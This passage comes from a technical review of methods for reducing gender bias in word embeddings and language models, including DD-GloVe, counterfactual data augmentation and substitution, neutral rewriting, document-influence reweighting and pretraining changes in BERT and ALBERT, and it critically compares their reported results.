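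The remaining term is the GloVe sum with an additional weight on each pair of co-occurring words:

$$f'(w, \tilde{w}) = 1 - \alpha \cdot \text{sgn}(u(w)) \cdot \text{sgn}(u(\tilde{w})) \cdot \max(d(w), d(\tilde{w}))$$

Here *u* is the cosine of a word with "she" minus its cosine with "he", and *d* is the difference between the *u* of a word and the *u* of its definition. If two words both lean female and the larger *d* is 0.2, the pair gets a weight of 0.92 when α is 0.4, the value An and colleagues used. If the words leaned in opposite directions, the weight would be 1.08. This weight is the only part of DD-GloVe that acts on pairs of neutral words like "nurse" and "receptionist", and its effect is small. It stays between about 0.9 and 1.1, and it changes how much an error on the pair counts, not the target $\log X_{ij}$ that the vectors have to reproduce.

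To find *g*, the program starts from "she" and "he" and selects the 30 words on each side whose definitions differ most in the same direction. Most of the words make sense ("actress", "nobleman"), but the lists also include "pilipinas", "yang" and "chicano".

DD-GloVe showed less gender bias on the WEAT than GloVe or GN-GloVe. The effect size for gender and career or family was 1.74 in GloVe, 1.80 in GN-GloVe and 1.25 in DD-GloVe. For mathematics and arts, the three figures were 1.07, 1.18 and 0.083. When it started from "black" and "white" instead of "she" and "he", DD-GloVe also reduced the association of African American names with unpleasant words from 1.18 to 0.80. Analogy scores hardly changed.

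The method did less well in a working system. It reduced the WinoBias gap from 11.1 points to 7.9, while GN-GloVe reduced it to 3.9. An and colleagues suggest that GN-GloVe had an advantage because its hand-made lists include the occupations in WinoBias. The results also depend heavily on the starting pair of words. With "woman" and "man", the career and family effect was 1.69, barely below that of plain GloVe. This seems to be because dictionaries also define "man" as a person of either sex, which makes it a poor marker of gender.

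An and colleagues tested DD-GloVe with one of the three tests that had revealed remaining gender bias in GN-GloVe. When they clustered the 500 most gender-biased words, the clusters matched the words' original gender bias with 60.7% accuracy, compared with 99.9% for GloVe and 99.8% for GN-GloVe. This large improvement shows that changing the training objective can break up the clusters. Double-Hard Debias, a post-hoc method in which Wang and colleagues remove a direction linked to word frequency before the gender direction, did slightly better, at 56.3%.

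It is hard to tell which part of DD-GloVe produces its improvements, because An and colleagues removed the loss terms one at a time but reported only the WEAT and analogy scores of the reduced versions. On the WEAT, most of the improvement came from the projection loss. Without it, the career and family effect was 1.76, no better than in plain GloVe, while removing the orthogonal or the definition loss made no real difference. So DD-GloVe's best-documented gains come from the same kind of penalty on a gender direction that GN-GloVe uses, with a better guide to which words it should apply to. DD-GloVe also trained for only about 40 passes, compared with 100 for the GloVe baseline. The 1.76 effect suggests that shorter training does not explain the WEAT result, but there is no such check for the clusters.

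The DD-GloVe paper reports no neighbour correlations or classifier results. This omission matters because Du and Joseph found that a classifier could still identify gender four times out of five from vectors that had passed the clustering test at 53%.

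## Can word vectors be debiased by changing the text they are trained on?

GN-GloVe and DD-GloVe still fit their vectors to word counts from biased text, whereas editing the text changes those counts. Researchers have tried swapping gendered words, replacing them with neutral ones, and removing the documents that add most to a bias score.

### Swapping gendered words

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, gave counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) its name and a general definition. For a dataset *D* of inputs *x* with correct answers *y*, and a rule *c* that swaps the gendered words in an input, the new dataset is

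$$D_{\text{aug}} = D \cup \{(c(x),\, y) : (x, y) \in D\}$$

The altered copy of a sentence keeps the original answer. In coreference resolution, a sentence about a doctor who ran because "he" was late is copied with "she" in place of "he", and in both versions the right answer links the pronoun to the doctor. Training on both versions therefore doesn't teach the system to treat them differently. Word embeddings are trained without labelled answers, so the algorithm just trains on both versions of the text.

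The simplest rule swaps every word on a hand-made list of 124 pairs, such as "king"–"queen" and "actor"–"actress". This produces some bad sentences, so Lu and colleagues added a two-part grammar rule. The program uses the part of speech to decide whether "her" becomes "him" or "his". It also leaves a gendered word alone if the word refers to the same person as a proper noun, because changing "Queen Elizabeth" to "King Elizabeth" would make the text false.

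Lu and colleagues measured bias as the average change in a model's score when "he" becomes "she" in template sentences about occupations. In a coreference system with fixed word vectors, CDA lowered this bias by 66%, the post-hoc method of Bolukbasi and colleagues by 32%, and the two together by 83%, with almost no loss of accuracy. A second system kept adjusting its word vectors during training. Debiasing those vectors beforehand lowered the bias by only 15%, apparently because the system relearned it from the text, while CDA lowered it by 68%. These comparisons favour CDA somewhat, since the test makes the same swap that CDA makes in training.

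The exception for proper nouns makes swapping less effective at reducing bias, because every sentence about a named person keeps its original pronouns. In a small language model, the grammar rule reduced the bias by 46%, compared with 85% when the program swapped every listed word.

### Substitution and paired names

Hall Maudslay and colleagues changed CDA in two ways. The first is counterfactual data substitution (CDS), which swaps the gendered words in a random half of the documents. It swaps them throughout a document or not at all, so that nobody changes gender halfway through. CDS also saves time because it doesn't lengthen the text, and word2vec's training time grows in proportion to text length. With CDA, each further kind of swap would double the text again.

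In the second change, the names intervention, Hall Maudslay and colleagues swap first names along with pronouns. If an article describes Tom as a powerful executive and then calls him "he", the grammar rule leaves the pronoun unchanged, so the text still links "he" with "executive". Swapping both the name and the pronoun breaks that link and keeps the sentence grammatical, and the program doesn't have to work out whom each pronoun refers to.

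Each name needs a fixed partner that is about as common and as strongly tied to one gender. Matching on frequency alone could pair John with Taylor, a name that both men and women have. Every male Taylor would then become John and stay male. Matching on gender alone could pair James with the much rarer Sybil. Most occurrences of "Sybil" in the edited text would then come from passages about men called James, so "Sybil" would behave like a male name.

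Hall Maudslay and colleagues therefore used both properties. They took first names from US Social Security records and plotted each by how many people of its main gender have it and how many of the other gender do. An algorithm then paired the names to minimize the total distance between partners. They paired the 2,500 most common names of each gender this way, and used name-recognition software to tell names from ordinary words, such as the name Rose from the flower.

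A toy example shows how each version affects the counts. Suppose that "engineer" occurs in 100 sentences, 90 with "he" and 10 with "she". In 60 of the "he" sentences and 6 of the "she" sentences, the pronoun refers to someone whose first name also appears. "Car" occurs in 30 of the 100 sentences.

| Count near "engineer" | Original | CDA, all listed words | CDA, grammar rule | CDS, grammar rule | CDS with names |
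|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 90 | 100 | 154 | 77 | 50 |
| she | 10 | 100 | 46 | 23 | 50 |
| male first names | 60 | 120 | 120 | 60 | 33 |
| female first names | 6 | 12 | 12 | 6 | 33 |
| car | 30 | 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

The CDS figures are averages because CDS chooses documents at random. Swapping all listed words balances the pronouns but leaves ten male names for every female one, and it produces sentences that call Tom "she". The grammar rule avoids those sentences but leaves "he" more than three times as common as "she". Only the version that also swaps names balances both pronouns and names.

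Hall Maudslay and colleagues worry that CDA with the grammar rule could strengthen a stereotype, because it duplicates the sentences about Tom unchanged. In the toy example, the "he" sentences that contain a name double from 60 to 120, but the rest of the text doubles too, so their share stays the same. The clearer problem is that these sentences remain as biased as before.

"Car" makes up the same share of the words near "engineer" in every version, because neither word is on any list. The vectors of the two words may shift a little, since each now occurs equally often with "he" and "she", but the words still appear together and have neighbours such as "brake" and "design" in common. Hall Maudslay and colleagues think this is right, because engineers may be involved with cars for reasons unrelated to gender. However, swapping also leaves "handsome" near "engineer", an association that George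 and colleagues traced to the surplus of male engineers in text.

### Swapping against the post-hoc method

To compare the methods, Hall Maudslay and colleagues trained word2vec on Gigaword, a large collection of English news text, and on Wikipedia. Their post-hoc baseline removes two gender directions instead of one, which worked better in early trials. They gave one version of this baseline the same 5,000 names. The table shows WEAT effect sizes for the association of men with maths or science and women with the arts. Zero means no bias, and a negative number means the association is reversed.

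| Method | Gigaword, maths | Gigaword, science | Wikipedia, maths | Wikipedia, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.64 | 1.51 |
| CDA, all listed words | 0.67 | 1.05 | 1.58 | 1.66 |
| CDA, grammar rule | 1.16 | 1.46 | 1.52 | 1.57 |
| CDS, grammar rule | 0.96 | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.53 |
| CDS with names | −0.19 | 0.48 | 1.05 | 1.37 |
| Post-hoc | −0.73 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 1.24 |
| Post-hoc with names | 0.30 | 0.54 | −0.46 | −0.42 |

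On Gigaword, as in the toy counts, the grammar rule did worse than swapping everything, and adding names did much better than either. On Wikipedia, no version of swapping came close to removing the bias. Post-hoc debiasing was generally a little better than swapping on this test. The gap was wider for career and family words, where the WEAT uses first names to represent gender. On Gigaword, CDS with names lowered that effect from 1.74 to 1.45, and the post-hoc method with names to 0.59.

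Text editing did better on indirect bias, which Hall Maudslay and colleagues measured with versions of Gonen and Goldberg's clustering and classifier tests. They scored the clusters by purity, which is 1 when the two clusters match the words' original gender lean exactly and 0 when they are unrelated to it. CDS with names reduced purity by 58% on Gigaword, to 0.420, and by 39% on Wikipedia, to 0.609. The post-hoc method with the same names reduced it by only 11% and 1%, so the long list of names can't fully explain the larger reductions from CDS.

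The exact percentages may be unreliable because Hall Maudslay and colleagues reduced the vectors to two dimensions before clustering them. They used t-SNE, an algorithm for drawing maps of high-dimensional data. Hargrave found in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Word Embeddings using Explicit Gender Free Corpus* that t-SNE is highly sensitive to the order of the input words. For one set of debiased vectors, changing the order moved the purity from 0.262 to 0.786. The improvement itself is more believable than its size, because it appeared on both corpora and because CDA with names gave nearly the same purity on Wikipedia as CDS did (0.594).

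The classifier test does not use t-SNE. On Wikipedia, a classifier still recovered the original gender lean of 88.9% of the words after CDS with names, where guessing would give 50%. This was the best result of the methods compared, but most of the gender information clearly remained.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues also tested whether the vectors keep the gender distinctions they should. They used 506 family analogies, such as "boy" is to "girl" as "nephew" is to "niece". The untreated vectors got 9.3% wrong on Gigaword and 8.7% on Wikipedia. The best post-hoc version did worse, getting 27.1% and 18.8% wrong. CDA and CDS made fewer errors than the untreated vectors, although the difference was not always significant on Wikipedia. Hall Maudslay and colleagues suggest that stereotypes in the untreated vectors sometimes led to wrong answers.

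Swapping did little harm to the vectors' performance on other tasks. For vectors trained on Gigaword, the correlation with human similarity ratings fell from 0.385 to 0.380 after CDS with names, and a film review classifier worked about as well as before. Neither task measures unfairness, so these results don't show whether a system built on the vectors would treat men and women more equally.

### Rewriting the text in neutral language

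Swapping balances "he" and "she" but keeps both words in the text. In *From Inclusive Language to Inclusive AI*, Bartl and Leavy (2024) replaced both with "they" in about 250 million tokens of web pages, news and Wikipedia. They also replaced 91 gendered nouns with neutral ones, such as "mankind" with "humankind". They trained word2vec once on the original text and once on the rewritten text, and applied the post-hoc method to the vectors from the original text for comparison.

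Bartl and Leavy took their tool from *NeuTral Rewriter* (2021), which describes one version based on hand-written rules and another based on a neural translation model. The neural version had done better in the original tests, but it turned email addresses and rare words into gibberish, so they used the rule-based one.

They report both the WEAT effect size and the raw WEAT statistic, which is the sum of *s* over one set of target words minus the sum over the other. Unlike the effect size, the raw statistic always falls when all the associations weaken by the same proportion.

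| Association | Raw statistic, before → after | Effect size, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Male/female names with career/family | 1.28 → 1.06 | 1.95 → 1.92 |
| Maths/arts with male/female words | 0.26 → 0.23 | 1.37 → 1.51 |
| Science/arts with male/female words | 0.20 → 0.19 | 0.86 → 1.04 |
| Stereotyped professions | 0.97 → 0.76 | 1.49 → 1.48 |
| Computing/childcare with male/female words | 0.81 → 0.69 | 1.87 → 1.18 |

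All five raw statistics fell, but the effect size rose for maths and science. This can happen when the associations get weaker and more uniform, because the effect size is measured relative to their spread.

Some of the decline may have nothing to do with gender. Bartl and Leavy also tested harmless associations, and the preference for flowers over insects fell by 7%, while that for musical instruments over weapons fell by 5%. The science result also fell by 5%, so it is not evidence of debiasing. The 22% fall for professions is more convincing. The post-hoc method still did much better on this measure, bringing four of the five raw statistics to about zero.

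Clustering accuracy fell from 66% to 64%, and classifier accuracy from 98% to 96%. Only one model was trained on each version of the text, so these two-point changes could be due to chance. Bartl and Leavy put more weight on the comparison with the post-hoc method, which raised clustering accuracy to 93%.

One likely reason for the small effect is that the rewriter doesn't change names. In one of the paper's examples, a fireman called Zachary becomes a firefighter whose pronoun is "they", but keeps his name. Millions of sentences like this tie occupations to male or female names. Training on the rewritten corpus also produces no vectors for "he" and "she", which would be a problem for any program that has to process ordinary English.

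Hargrave's own method also neutralises names. It replaces both "he" and "she" with a single token, does the same for 76 other pairs, and replaces 7,082 first names with one shared token. After GloVe training, the program makes separate vectors for "he" and "she" by copying their shared vector and appending one extra number, positive for male and negative for female. Every other word gets a zero in that position, so direct bias is zero by construction.

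Hargrave trained vectors on five samples of Wikipedia, and in every sample a classifier still recovered the original gender lean of at least 97.9% of the words. Clustering accuracy stayed near 99% in two samples but fell to around 70% in the other three. Those three had many nautical terms, like "torpedoed" and "drydock", among their most female-leaning words, presumably because writers call ships "she". After treatment, the ship words formed one cluster and nearly all the other words formed the second. The lower accuracy is therefore due more to the ship words than to any change in stereotypes about people.

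Even when the pronouns and common names are identical for men and women, the surrounding words still reveal gender. Hargrave suggests that GloVe may limit the benefit because it takes the logarithm of each count and caps the weight of frequent pairs. A shared token that occurs millions of times then has less influence than its frequency alone would give it. This may partly explain why Hall Maudslay and colleagues got better results with word2vec, though the two studies also used different text.

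### Finding the documents that cause the bias

Instead of editing every document, a developer could look for the few that matter most. Brunet, Alkalay-Houlihan and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings*, define a document's differential bias as the bias of the vectors trained on the full corpus minus the bias of the vectors trained without that document:

$$\Delta_k B = B(w) - B(\tilde{w})$$

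Retraining once per document would take far too long, so they estimate the new vectors. GloVe's table of counts is the sum of one small table for each document, and removing document *k* just subtracts its table. Brunet and colleagues then treat the context vectors and offsets as fixed, which lets them solve for each word separately:

$$\tilde{w}_i \approx w_i - \frac{1}{V} H_i^{-1}\left[\nabla L(\tilde{X}_i) - \nabla L(X_i)\right]$$

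Here $X_i$ is word *i*'s row of counts, $\tilde{X}_i$ is the same row without the document, and *V* is the number of words in the vocabulary. The bracket is the change in the slope of the word's training loss, and $H_i$ is the curvature of the loss, or how quickly the slope changes as the vector moves. Together they give an estimate of how far the vector's best position has shifted. Only the words in the WEAT affect the bias score, so the program can ignore the rest.

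Brunet and colleagues tested the estimates on 20 years of *New York Times* articles and on Simple English Wikipedia. They removed sets of documents, retrained, and found that the actual changes in the WEAT matched the predictions very closely ($r^2$ of at least 0.985). Removing the 10,000 *Times* articles that contributed most to the science and arts bias (less than 1% of the total) also reduced the bias in word2vec. The effect size fell from 1.35 to 0.11, with no significant change in analogy scores.

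Most of the influential articles affected the bias in the direction one would expect. For example, obituaries of male scientists increased it, and an article on the glass ceiling for women in astronomy reduced it. Some of the most influential articles contained none of the WEAT's science or arts words, only related ones, so a simple search for the WEAT's words would have missed these articles.

However, a large share of these articles either dealt with astronomy or contained the word "hers", and "astronomy" and "hers" were the rarest words in their WEAT sets. A rare word's vector depends on few sentences, so removing a handful of articles can change it a lot and shift the WEAT average. Brunet and colleagues point out that this makes the WEAT easy to manipulate. Removing just 0.07% of the articles reversed the bias score in GloVe, but it is hard to believe that this reversed the stereotype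 itself. They found a similar shift when they measured projection on a gender direction, but they used the same words, so it isn't known whether the vectors for "nurse" or "receptionist" changed at all.

McGovern (2021), in *A Source-Criticism Debiasing Method for GloVe Embeddings*, keeps all the documents and changes how much each one counts. If $\beta_k$ is the estimated differential bias of document *k*, and $X^{(k)}$ is its table of counts, the adjusted counts are

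$$X' = X - \beta_k X^{(k)}$$

Documents that increase the bias therefore count for slightly less, and those that reduce it count for slightly more. The program then updates the vectors with Brunet and colleagues' formula, without retraining. On Simple English Wikipedia, the science and arts effect fell from 0.577 to 0.461, averaged over ten trials, and analogy scores stayed about the same.

The gain is small, and McGovern did not test its significance. Brunet and colleagues' vectors from the same kind of corpus varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.15. The method also updates only the vectors of words in the chosen WEAT, so a developer has to repeat it for every bias. *Cross-Loss Influence Functions to Explain Deep Network Representations* (2020) extends the idea of document influence to other networks and uses the influential examples to fine-tune word2vec.

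### Languages with grammatical gender

In English, changing the gender of a sentence usually means changing a pronoun or a noun. In Spanish, "el ingeniero experto" (the skilled male engineer) has to become "la ingeniera experta", with a new article and adjective ending. Changing only the noun gives the ungrammatical "el ingeniera experto". *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues, 2019) solves this with a program that analyses the grammar of the sentence, changes the gender of one noun that refers to a person, works out which other words must change, and generates their new forms.

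The third step uses a probability model over the grammatical tags *m* of all the words in the sentence:

$$\Pr(m \mid T, p) \propto \prod_{(i,j,\ell) \in T} \phi_i(m_i)\,\psi(m_i, m_j \mid p_i, p_j, \ell)$$

The tree *T* links each word *i* to a word *j* by a grammatical relation *ℓ*, and *p* lists the parts of speech. The factor ψ is high when two linked words, such as an adjective and its noun, agree as their relation requires. The factor φ favours each word's original tag, so that the program changes as little as possible. On sentences that native speakers had converted by hand, the program produced the right form for 90% of the other words in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew.

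The usual bias tests for word vectors don't apply to these languages, so Zmigrod and colleagues trained language models on a million Wikipedia sentences per language. They compared how likely each model was to begin a sentence with the masculine or the feminine form of phrases like "the good engineer". Their method reduced the gap by an average factor of 2.5, ranging from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish.

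Plain swapping was less reliable. For "the good engineer" in Spanish, the log ratio of masculine to feminine was 3.71 with the original text, 3.85 after plain swapping and 1.96 with the new method. These figures come from the paper's list of log-likelihoods, but its summary table gives 6.2 for plain swapping. After plain swapping, the model gave the ungrammatical "el ingeniera bueno" a higher likelihood than the correct "el ingeniero bueno".

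The program still makes mistakes. In a Spanish sentence saying that a man is an engineer and a writer, it may change "engineer" and leave "writer" masculine, because it can't detect that both nouns refer to the same person. "Alemán" can mean a German man or the German language, and the program should change it only when it means the man. *Reducing Gender Bias in Neural Machine Translation as a Domain Adaptation Problem* (2020) points out a further problem with translation data, which is that a program must make the same swap in both languages.

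Grammatical gender also affects words that have nothing to do with people. The Italian words "viaggio" (journey) and "gita" (trip) have similar meanings, but the first is masculine and the second feminine, so they appear with different forms of the same adjectives. *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?* (Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg, 2019) found that pairs of Italian nouns with the same gender had an average cosine similarity 0.057 higher than pairs with different genders. For the English translations of the same pairs, the difference was only 0.009.

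Zeroing the projection on the gender direction after training barely helped, reducing the Italian difference only to 0.049. Gonen and colleagues then changed the context words to a single gender during word2vec training, but left the target words unchanged to keep every word in the vocabulary. This reduced the difference to 0.013, closing 92% of the gap with English. In German, replacing context words with their dictionary forms closed the whole gap. The new vectors also matched human similarity ratings slightly better in both languages.

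The details of how words were replaced greatly affected the results. The Italian word "delle" has two masculine counterparts, the common "dei" and the rarer "degli". If a program always chooses "degli", the word becomes unusually frequent near feminine nouns and so still marks them as feminine. Before Gonen and colleagues fixed problems like this, the same approach closed only 35% of the gap in Italian and 12% in German.

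In *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, McCurdy and Serbetçi (2020) reduced every word in film subtitles to its dictionary form. The link between masculine nouns and male words nearly disappeared in German and Spanish, and the career and family stereotype weakened in English and German. In *An exploration of the encoding of grammatical gender in word embeddings*, Veeman and Basirat (2020) found that removing articles and similar markers from the text made a noun's gender much harder for a classifier to recover.

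Editing the text therefore works very well when the gender signal comes from a limited set of word forms that a program can look up. Social stereotypes are harder to remove, because almost any word can carry them.

### The limits of word lists and of two genders

All the swapping methods depend on a list of word pairs that someone has chosen. Lu and colleagues' list pairs "manager" with "manageress", which Hall Maudslay and colleagues think may do harm. Swapping that pair turns "he is a manager" into "she is a manageress", so it never puts "manager" in a female context, although English speakers now use the word for both sexes. *De-amplifying Bias from Differential Privacy in Language Model Fine-tuning* (2024) uses a list that still includes the pair.

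Some words, such as "breastfeed" and "uterus", are tied to female bodies and have no male counterpart, so swapping the gendered words around them can produce nonsense. *Fairness and Bias in Multimodal AI* (2024) repeats an example in which a man has hot flashes because of menopause. In *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, Tokpo and Calders (2023) train a model to write the swapped sentence instead of looking words up in a list, so that it can handle words outside the list and produce fewer ungrammatical sentences.

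Lists of names have limits too. The Social Security records cover only the United States and leave out nicknames. Hall Maudslay and colleagues suggested that swapping names might also reduce racial bias, since psychologists often use names to signal race. But they expected suitable pairs of names to be hard to find, and knew of no one who had tried it.

Swapping paired words also treats gender as binary, so exchanging "he" and "she" doesn't help people who use neither. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (2025) argues that classifying people only as men or women can contribute to the erasure of transgender and gender-diverse people. Rewriting with "they" avoids paired words, and *From 'Showgirls' to 'Performers'* (2024) found less harmful output after prompts with words related to LGBTQ+ people when large language models were fine-tuned on text with neutral nouns. However, Bartl and Leavy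 evaluated their word vectors only with tests that compare men and women, so their results don't show whether neutral text improves how the vectors represent anyone else.

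## Does pretraining a language model differently make it less biased?

Training word vectors on an edited text takes little compute, but pretraining a language model takes far more. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) puts a single run of BERT, a small model by current standards, at more than 500 GPU-hours (hours of work for one graphics processor). Many researchers therefore start from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly or fully trained model, and continue pretraining it on altered text or with altered settings. Such a model has usually learned stereotypes already, so the new training can only weaken them. Testing whether a model can avoid learning them requires pretraining it from scratch, starting with random weights.

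### When models learn stereotypes

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured bias in more than 780 checkpoints from several families of models, using StereoSet and a similar test, CrowS-Pairs. Each CrowS-Pairs item contains a stereotyped sentence and a less stereotyped version of it. The score is the percentage of items in which the model assigns the stereotyped sentence a higher probability, so 50% means no preference.

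In OLMo 2 1B, an open next-word model with about a billion weights, bias rose most sharply in the first 130,000 steps, about 7% of pretraining, and then levelled off. The model's general language skills developed over the same period. From around step 2,000, the model tended to favour a stereotype more strongly when the words in that stereotype occurred together unusually often in the training text. Yahia and colleagues suggest that models learn stereotypes from the same word statistics that teach them the language. Their evidence is a correlation, but it fits what is known about GloVe, which is trained to reproduce those statistics directly.

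They also compared 25 models that differed only in their pretraining data and found that ordinary changes to the data had no reliable effect. Models trained on only one of two large text collections scored 60.97% and 61.92% on StereoSet, but a model trained on a mixture of the two, with three quarters from the second, scored 63.49%.

A model's bias score also depends partly on chance. Ten 410-million-weight models that differed only in their random seed had overall CrowS-Pairs scores within 3.94 points of one another, but their scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by as much as 19.44 points. An experiment with one model per condition can therefore show an apparent reduction in bias that is due to chance, especially when it reports separate scores for each kind of bias.

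The prediction task may also affect bias. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compares masked models and next-word models trained on the same open data. The masked models chose gender-neutral pronouns much more often in Winogender sentences. Both kinds showed a strong male bias, slightly stronger in the next-word models. The comparison isn't exact, because the masked models filled in a gap while the next-word models scored whole sentences.

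### Penalties on a language model's loss

Early attempts to change the objective used LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads one word at a time and takes little compute to train. In *Identifying and Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models*, Bordia and Bowman (2019) penalised the projection of neutral words onto the directions along which pairs such as "man" and "woman" differ most. The penalty closely resembles the one in GN-GloVe. They applied it only to the input word vectors, because applying it to the output vectors as well made the model much worse at predicting text.

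Bordia and Bowman had each model write about a million words, then compared how often each word appeared near male and female words. For models trained on news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, a penalty with a weight of 0.5 reduced the average bias from 0.51 to 0.34, but a weight of 1 raised it to 0.62. Results on two other corpora were similar. The results also depended on what counted as "near", which for these figures meant within ten words on either side. When Bordia and Bowman instead included words at any distance but counted distant ones less, a penalty weight of 0.5 raised the bias in the news models from 0.43 to 0.79.

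Yusu Qian, Muaz and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function*, applied their penalty to the model's predictions instead of its vectors:

$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(L^{CE}(t) + \frac{\lambda}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big|\log\frac{\hat{y}_{f_i,t}}{\hat{y}_{m_i,t}}\Big|\Big)$$

Here $L^{CE}(t)$ is the ordinary prediction loss at position *t* in a text of *T* words, and $\hat{y}$ is the probability that the model gives a word at that position. The words $f_i$ and $m_i$ form one of *G* gendered pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "actress" and "actor", and λ sets the weight of the penalty. If the model gives "he" a probability of 0.08 and "she" 0.02 after "The doctor said that", this pair adds |log 0.25|, or 1.39, to the inner sum, whereas it would add nothing if the two probabilities were equal.

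The penalty applies at every position, including after "My sister said that", where the model should assign a high probability to "she". Yusu Qian and her co-authors suggest a version that takes context into account but did not build one.

Each model was trained on about 8 million tokens from the *Daily Mail*. In the table, the "job to gender" test compares the probabilities of words like "man" and "woman" after "The doctor is a". The "gender to job" test compares the probability of "doctor" after "He is a" and "She is a". Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts new text, so lower is better.

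| Model | Bias in generated text | Job to gender | Gender to job | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 0.531 | 1.447 | 97.8 | 117.8 |
| Bordia and Bowman's penalty | 0.381 | 1.861 | 108.7 | 114.4 |
| CDA | 0.208 | 0.703 | 56.8 | 118.0 |
| Equalising penalty, λ = 1 | 0.218 | 0.000 | 1.0 | 121.0 |
| Equalising penalty, λ = 0.5, with CDA | 0.205 | 0.000 | 0.2 | 118.0 |

The untreated model amplified the bias in its training text, which scored only 0.340 on the same measure. The zeros for "job to gender" are unsurprising, since that test measures the ratios that the penalty equalises. The "gender to job" test is more informative because the penalty doesn't target it directly, and bias on that test fell by 99%.

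CDA left more than half of that bias in place, although it gave male and female words identical contexts. Yusu Qian and colleagues conclude that balancing the data isn't enough. However, all their models started from pretrained GloVe vectors, so some of the CDA model's bias may have come from them.

### Swapped text and dropout in BERT and ALBERT

Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) applied these ideas to larger models in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*. They used BERT Large, which has 334 million weights, and ALBERT Large, a related model that reuses its weights across layers and has only 18 million.

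Webster and colleagues tested CDA and dropout. Dropout switches off a random share of a network's signals at each training step, which prevents the network from relying too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally use it to stop a model from memorising its training data. The researchers thought it might also weaken the associations between words in a sentence. Unlike CDA, dropout needs no word list.

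Only the main counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) models were trained from scratch. Webster and colleagues pretrained BERT for a million steps and ALBERT for 125,000 on text containing both the original and the swapped sentences, which they call two-sided CDA. For the dropout models, they continued training the public models. They trained BERT for another 100,000 steps on Wikipedia, raising dropout from 10% to 15% for the attention weights and to 20% for the hidden layers. The public ALBERT uses no dropout, and they set it to 5%. They chose the values that gave the lowest bias scores of those they tried.

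The study used four measures of bias. In DisCo, the model completes sentences such as "Maria studied ___ at college", and the score is the average number of completions per template that it produces significantly more often for one gender. One version uses names and the other uses terms such as "the poetess". The Winogender score is the correlation between a model's tendency to link "she" to an occupation and the share of women in that occupation. The similarity test compares how close in meaning the model rates "A nurse is walking" to "A woman is walking" and to "A man is walking", then correlates the difference with the share of women in the occupation. For Bias in Bios, the measure is how steeply the gap in true positive rates rises with an occupation's gender imbalance.

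| Measure | BERT, public | BERT, dropout | BERT, CDA | ALBERT, public | ALBERT, dropout | ALBERT, CDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogender | 0.37 ± 0.03 | 0.10 ± 0.08 | 0.25 ± 0.08 | 0.50 ± 0.03 | 0.21 ± 0.06 | 0.12 ± 0.12 |
| Similarity | 0.56 ± 0.02 | 0.43 ± 0.07 | 0.06 ± 0.21 | 0.64 ± 0.06 | 0.51 ± 0.06 | 0.20 ± 0.05 |
| Bias in Bios | 0.29 ± 0.03 | 0.29 ± 0.02 | 0.32 ± 0.04 | 0.36 ± 0.02 | 0.36 ± 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.03 |
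| DisCo, terms | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| DisCo, names | 3.4 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 3.7 |
| *Accuracy:* coreference | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| *Accuracy:* similarity | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| *Accuracy:* biographies | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

CDA and dropout both reduced bias in BERT and ALBERT on the Winogender and similarity tests. CDA barely reduced accuracy, while dropout lowered BERT's coreference score by five points. On DisCo, dropout worked well in BERT but slightly increased bias in ALBERT.

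Neither treatment helped on Bias in Bios, the only one of the four measures that uses real text about real people. Webster and colleagues warn that some of the dataset's labels are wrong. They also point out that a model with no concept of gender would score zero on the other three tests, while equal accuracy on biographies may require a model to know that writers describe men and women differently. Even so, the Winogender and similarity results don't show that a treated model would sort CVs more fairly.

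Webster and colleagues also report no matching control run on unswapped text. They trained the CDA models in new runs, so these models differ from the public ones in more than the swapped text. The ± figures cover only the variation over five repeats of the task training, not the variation between pretraining runs.

Webster and colleagues also tried a one-sided version of CDA, in which they continued pretraining the public models on only the swapped sentences. This moved bias scores further, but sometimes too far. Some correlations became negative, meaning the model now associated occupations with the opposite gender from the one in the original data.

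CDA barely changed the DisCo score for names, which weren't on the word list. To test whether CDA's effect could spread to unlisted words, Webster and colleagues replaced only names starting with A to M and tested names starting with N to Z. They continued pretraining the public BERT Large for 100,000 steps on both original and altered sentences. They chose each replacement name from the same gender, the opposite gender or a random gender.

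| DisCo score | Untreated | Same gender | Opposite gender | Random gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names A–M (treated) | 3.9 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Names N–Z (untreated) | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| Terms (untreated) | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

With random replacement, the score fell by 69% for the treated names and by 20% for the untreated ones. Webster and colleagues take this as a sign that CDA weakens the link between a context and the concept of gender, beyond the words it swaps.

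The pattern is hard to explain by counting male and female names, though. If a sentence originally names a man, opposite-gender replacement gives its context one male and one female name. Random replacement worked better even though it is less balanced, with an average of three male names for every female one. Same-gender replacement doesn't change the balance at all, but it still lowered the score for A–M names by 36%. Some of the fall must therefore have another cause, perhaps the extra training or the mixing of names. The effect on N–Z names is small enough that it would need repeated runs to confirm.

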